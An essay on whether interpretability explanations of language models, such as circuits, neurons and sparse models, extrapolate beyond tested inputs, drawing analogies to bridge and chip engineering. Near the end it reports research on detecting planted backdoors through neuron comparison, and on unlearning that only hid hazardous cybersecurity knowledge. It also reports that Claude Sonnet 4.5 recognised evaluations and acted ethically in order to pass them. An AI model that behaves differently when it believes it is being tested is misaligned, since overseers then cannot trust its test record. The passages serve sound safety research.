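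According to Geiger and colleagues, an explanation is likely to guide such predictions if its variables correspond to representations native to the system, meaning suited to how the system works, but there is little hope that it will if the representations are foreign to the system. This fits what happened to the flexible maps. A map that works like a look-up table for familiar names has no entry for a new one, whereas a network that tracks who is giving should treat a new name like any other.

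A native representation is hard to recognise beforehand. If the only sign of one is that predictions based on it turn out right, the condition gives no reason to trust those predictions until someone has checked them. The network's design provides some independent evidence. Each layer begins by adding up weighted inputs, so it can readily use a quantity that an earlier layer represents linearly. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to find causal variables, which helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on changed versions of a task.

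But not all networks represent information linearly. Some small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so the positions are nested like the layers of an onion. Geiger and colleagues knew of no quantity that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly. That is encouraging, though most researchers have looked for linear representations.

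They add that predicting new behaviour also requires knowledge of how the system learns. People tend to propose short, general algorithms, and some evidence suggests that training tends to produce short, general solutions too. If it does, we have a reason beyond the test inputs to think a simple explanation is more likely to be right, which would help at step 4. This reason is rather weak at present. In Li and colleagues' experiment with strings of brackets, networks trained on the same data learned different rules, and transformers that add perfectly sometimes use neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm. A theory of learning would have to predict which of these outcomes to expect.

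### Saying which rivals remain

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. They compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment changes whenever topic does in a dataset, the data can't show which of the two a feature represents. More texts of the same sort won't help, but texts that break this pattern, such as negative reviews of comedies, might.

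In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had shown. The figure is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Typically, a patching experiment shows an average effect over many prompts, but the paper describes it as if it had found *the* circuit for a behaviour.

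Some uses of an explanation don't require it to be the only one that fits. Researchers can sort texts into two classes using features that are mixed together, provided the mixing is linear. To steer a model towards a concept, they may need only the group of features related to it. But to edit one item of knowledge without disturbing others, they need to separate the individual features, so rival explanations that don't matter for classification can make an edit fail.

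Likewise, if every remaining explanation predicts the same result in a new case, it doesn't matter for that prediction which one is right. The remedy for the Millennium Bridge was the same whichever explanation of its sway was right, but the explanation did matter for bridges that sway much more slowly. Step 3 therefore has to be checked separately for each prediction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. In the example with two redundant parts, a researcher who had run only the first kind of test should report that either part is enough and that nothing more can be concluded from the data. This is good advice, but hard to follow when studying a language model. Méloux and colleagues could list competing explanations because their networks had only a handful of neurons, and even then they had to leave many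 explanations out.

### How engineers eliminate rivals

Engineers face the same problem when a beam sags more than calculated. Its cross-section may be smaller than assumed, or a support may have settled. Either could explain the sag, but they have different consequences under a heavier load. An engineer can check both without applying that load, by measuring the cross-section and surveying the support.

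Network researchers can run some tests like these. If they have a network's weights, they can give a single attention head any input values and calculate its response exactly. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with the name mover heads.

Researchers' descriptions of a network component usually don't cover the conditions it will meet. A steel bar's yield strength means the same thing in every bridge, and engineers can calculate the stress that a new load will put on it. But nobody can tell what values an unfamiliar kind of sentence will send to an attention head without running the sentence through the network. Researchers can therefore know exactly how the head responds to each set of values and still be unable to predict its response to that sentence.

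### Which claims the argument defeats

The inheritance argument does show that a circuit's high score on one set of prompts isn't enough to justify calling it the mechanism for a behaviour and expecting it to explain that behaviour on quite different prompts. Researchers who study language models often make this claim. But rival explanations are easy to find in small networks, and nobody has shown that they become rare in large ones. The GPT-2 circuit also went wrong on sentences that differed only modestly from the originals.

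Having more than one explanation that fits is even more damaging to claims that something is absent. Suppose a developer ablates the components that seem to give a model some dangerous ability, and the ability disappears on every test prompt. To predict that it will not return on other prompts, the developer has to rule out every other route to it, including routes that are inactive on the test prompts. A circuit that perfectly explains the tested behaviour provides no evidence about the inactive routes.

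A modest claim that several rival explanations share can extrapolate even if the details on which they differ do not. For example, "these heads copy names" was true under each of the rival accounts of GPT-2, and the same heads did the same general job when the sentences changed. The argument also doesn't affect predictions that someone can deduce from the weights, and it gives little reason to doubt ordinary statistical predictions about more inputs of the kind already tested.

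Some explanations fall between these. Researchers have deliberately tried to replace them and failed, after comparing them with random networks, trying to construct rivals, and running the inputs on which the rivals disagree. Step 4 is too strong for such an explanation, because the evidence for the explanation includes the failure of specific alternatives as well as a good match. Our confidence in it should depend on how thoroughly people searched for alternatives, but nobody yet knows how to measure that for a language model.

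## Neurons in large language models as candidate standard parts

Bridge designers can rule out many rival explanations before a bridge exists, because laboratories have already measured the steel. Chip designers rely on standard cells in the same way. If language models contained comparable parts, researchers could characterise each part once and apply that description to any prompt, including kinds nobody has tried.

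The neuron is the obvious candidate for a standard part. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its neurons to the program's variables. People understand an unfamiliar program much faster once they know what each variable stands for. For several years, many interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study, but some changed their minds in 2026.

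### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) recalls two studies from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

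The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more things to keep track of than neurons will store unrelated things in the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have to keep track of cars, cats and trumpets. The network could give each of these a direction in the plane of the two neurons' values, 120° apart:

car = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), trumpet = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron detects cats by multiplying the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. A picture of a cat gives 1. A picture of a car gives −0.5, which the later neuron replaces with zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three things, as long as those things seldom appear together. If a car and a cat are in the same picture, the values are (0.5, 0.87), and the network detects each at only half strength.

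A neuron in such a network would make a poor standard part. If the first neuron's value is 0.5, the picture might contain a faint car, or a clear car and a cat, and telling which requires the other neuron's value. Many other groupings would also have worked almost as well, so knowing some of the things that activate a neuron would do little to help predict the rest.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists further reasons why researchers gave up on neurons. Descriptions of a neuron changed when researchers used a different dataset to write them, the way a network represented a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to involve many neurons. The first problem is the most serious for extrapolation because it suggests that the descriptions were partly about the dataset.

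Many researchers therefore trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, and studied its features instead of the neurons. But the features describe the original network only approximately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the values at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's approximation of them, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit of features would require replacements at several points at once. The resulting circuit, however detailed, would describe a slightly different network from the original.

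### Goodfire's case for neurons

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, argues in an essay he calls a working hypothesis that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

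He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on the network's design. When he retrained it with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, they should have packed unrelated things together instead.

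*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. This explanation is tidier than saying the neuron detects cats and cars, and it also lets researchers predict what else might activate the neuron and test the prediction by drawing new V shapes.

In language models, a neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata and his colleagues describe its two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, they estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages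 and to steam engines.

He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but a researcher who had studied the neuron at the first stage would have been unlikely to predict the third, so even a neuron that is easy to explain can be hard to extrapolate from.

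### Removing the weak activations

Cammarata's colleagues published measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, a gate g and a second sum u:

activation = s(g) × u

The function s leaves a large positive gate almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into nearly zero. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

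In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of these groups. For each token, the team ablated the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activations in the selected experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss was 2 before the ablation, a 2.9% rise would lower the typical probability from 13.5% to about 12.8%.

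That is a small increase in average loss, but the damage could be concentrated in a few tokens. The loss would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and each of the others became about 330 times less probable. A researcher who wanted to ignore the weak activations would have to know whether to expect slight damage to many tokens or severe damage to a few on the text in question.

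A group of researchers who post as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, point out that the test left one expert alone, the shared expert that runs on every token. If one counts its neurons too, Goodfire kept about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%. (When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.)

They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families followed the same pattern, though in one the number rose by only 40%. Explaining one token of the largest Gemma's output neuron by neuron would therefore require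 combining hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

inneratom-ai also question how selective the neurons in experts really are. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the selectivity seemed to come from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. They have not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire studied, where the router pays less attention to which token it is handling.

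### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write a short description of each one. The team then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, a language model read a description and judged whether a given passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. This is fairly easy, since hardly any random text is about the Titanic. The 95% figure also doesn't measure how often a positive verdict is right. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its positive verdicts would be right.

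The second test was more demanding. The team removed a neuron, substituted values that a model had predicted for each token from the neuron's description, and measured how much of the damage this undid. On strong activations, it undid 73% of the damage that any substitute could have undone. A description with this score contains much of the information that the rest of the network uses from the neuron.

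These two tests require extrapolation only if the passages differ in kind from those the agents used to write the descriptions. In the third test, which does require extrapolation, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A list of past activations could not have supplied an example of this, just as the log of lorries had no entry for a 60-tonne crane.

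Still, the prediction was only that text fitting the description better would activate the neuron more, whereas a beam formula also gives the size of the effect. The test also doesn't show what else activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues found one neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could have passed the writing test perfectly, but someone relying on it would not have expected the neuron to respond to tornadoes.

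testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a broader version of this complaint. Interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, so what matters is how well the descriptions work on unfamiliar text. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests a sensible baseline, which is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt would.

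### A datasheet for a neuron

The datasheet for the 7400 chip lists what users need to know about its gates. A comparison with what researchers can now write down about a neuron gives mixed results:

| | Logic gate | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Table covering every valid input | Exact formula for its numbers, but only a short description of the text that activates it |
| Stated limits | Supply voltage, temperature and load | Strong activations |
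| Tolerance | Guaranteed worst case | Average score on samples of text |
| Combination | Rules that keep every valid circuit within limits | Exact arithmetic, but no rule for combining descriptions |
| Further training | Does not apply | Fine-tuning seems to reuse existing functions |

Goodfire states that neuron descriptions are most precise when activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also where neurons have most of their influence. A chip designer can check the supply voltage before switching the chip on, but a researcher usually finds out whether a prompt puts a neuron in this range by running the model on that prompt, and by then there is less need for a prediction.

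A description of a neuron also has to cover its effect on the rest of the model. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about John the Evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Looking at outputs makes such neurons less puzzling, and a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

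They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is one of the more encouraging results for treating neurons as standard parts. Logic gates can be combined freely partly because they all use the same voltages for 0 and 1, and a shared meaning across layers might similarly make neurons easier to combine.

Neurons don't restore a clean signal the way a logic gate does. Suppose someone replaced the values of all 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma needs for one token with guesses based on descriptions, and each guess added an error of size 1 to the same quantity. If the errors were unrelated, they would typically add up to about 535, but if they all had the same sign, they would add up to 286,000. Success in replacing one neuron at a time doesn't show which total is closer to the truth, and the errors may well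 be related because training adjusted the neurons together.

People would also need far more datasheets for neurons than for standard cells. Chip designers reuse each cell many times, whereas the largest Gemma has about 1.3 million neurons, each with its own weights. AI agents can write that many descriptions, which human researchers could not realistically have done, but a mistake about each neuron has to be found separately.

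The descriptions would be more useful if they still held after further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in models before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Some of the models had deliberately planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a certain trigger, and comparing neurons helped an auditor find such hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

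These results suggest that the parts are stable, but also that knowing the parts may not be enough to predict the whole. If a model can acquire a backdoor while its neurons keep their old functions, even a complete set of old descriptions would not reveal it. Acquiring the backdoor changes how strongly the neurons act and what activates them, much like rewiring a circuit without replacing any of its gates.

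### Training networks to have simpler parts

Developers can also train models to have simpler parts from the start. In the November 2025 paper *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed.

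The remaining circuit was about one-sixteenth the size of the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model with the same loss. In the circuit for closing a Python quotation, for example, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the quotation.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, partly by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. From the way the circuit's parts combine, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and could make the model close too few brackets, and the model did make this mistake. An engineer can similarly work out from drawings which load will overstress a beam.

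The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have many billions. Engineers also spend more to make bridges predictable, but a safety factor of 1.67 on a steel beam doesn't make a bridge 100 times as expensive.

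Part of this drawback may come from the method. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became easier to interpret without getting larger, as a side effect of changes meant to help deep networks learn. But he was judging whether he could tell what individual neurons respond to, while the sparse circuits had to meet the harder standard of doing their tasks with everything else removed.

Sparse training makes a network somewhat more like a designed artifact. Limiting the connections is a design rule, like the minimum gap between wires on a chip, and it removes many of the routes by which one part could affect another. But nobody chose what each neuron would do. Researchers still had to discover the circuits by pruning the models on chosen tasks, so a pruned circuit could omit something that matters only on other inputs. A sparsely trained network is more like Thompson and Layzell's clocked circuit,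 which no one designed but which evolved under conditions that made it easier to analyse.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

Gao also defends what researchers call ambitious interpretability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes its aim as fully understanding neural networks from the bottom up, and contrasts it with a pragmatic approach that starts from safety tasks where progress can be measured.

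The best-known advocate of the pragmatic approach is Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The goal still seemed far out of reach to them, though they couldn't rule out reaching it with more time and money. In *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says more bluntly that models are too complex and messy for the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, summarises Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

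One of the team's reasons directly concerns extrapolation. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to be more robust than an ordinary one, and so to work better on new kinds of data, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that it mostly didn't. This counts against features from autoencoders more than against neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without using labelled examples. Those neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

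Nanda's team also argue that partial knowledge is already useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

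A prediction based only on the test record would have been badly wrong, and the researchers discovered this without a full account of the model. But they observed the 8% rate in an altered model whose ability to recognise tests they had only partly suppressed, so the rate in ordinary use remains unknown. Similarly, an engineer who knew only that a bridge was weaker than its load tests suggested would close it, but still wouldn't know how much it could carry.

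Goodfire's work has not ended the disagreement. According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

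Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function he can name, while Hilton appears to want an explanation of how the model produces its behaviour. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers have not yet settled what a network's units of computation are, which makes any such percentage hard to interpret.

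Hilton's standard is the relevant one for extrapolation. Goodfire has good evidence that many neurons in large models have functions people can describe, and its writing test shows that some descriptions hold beyond the observed range. A test of the whole model would be to use the descriptions to predict its response to a new kind of prompt without running it. Hilton's colleagues have not managed the equivalent for AlgZoo's 16-neuron network, even though they can roughly describe five of its neurons.
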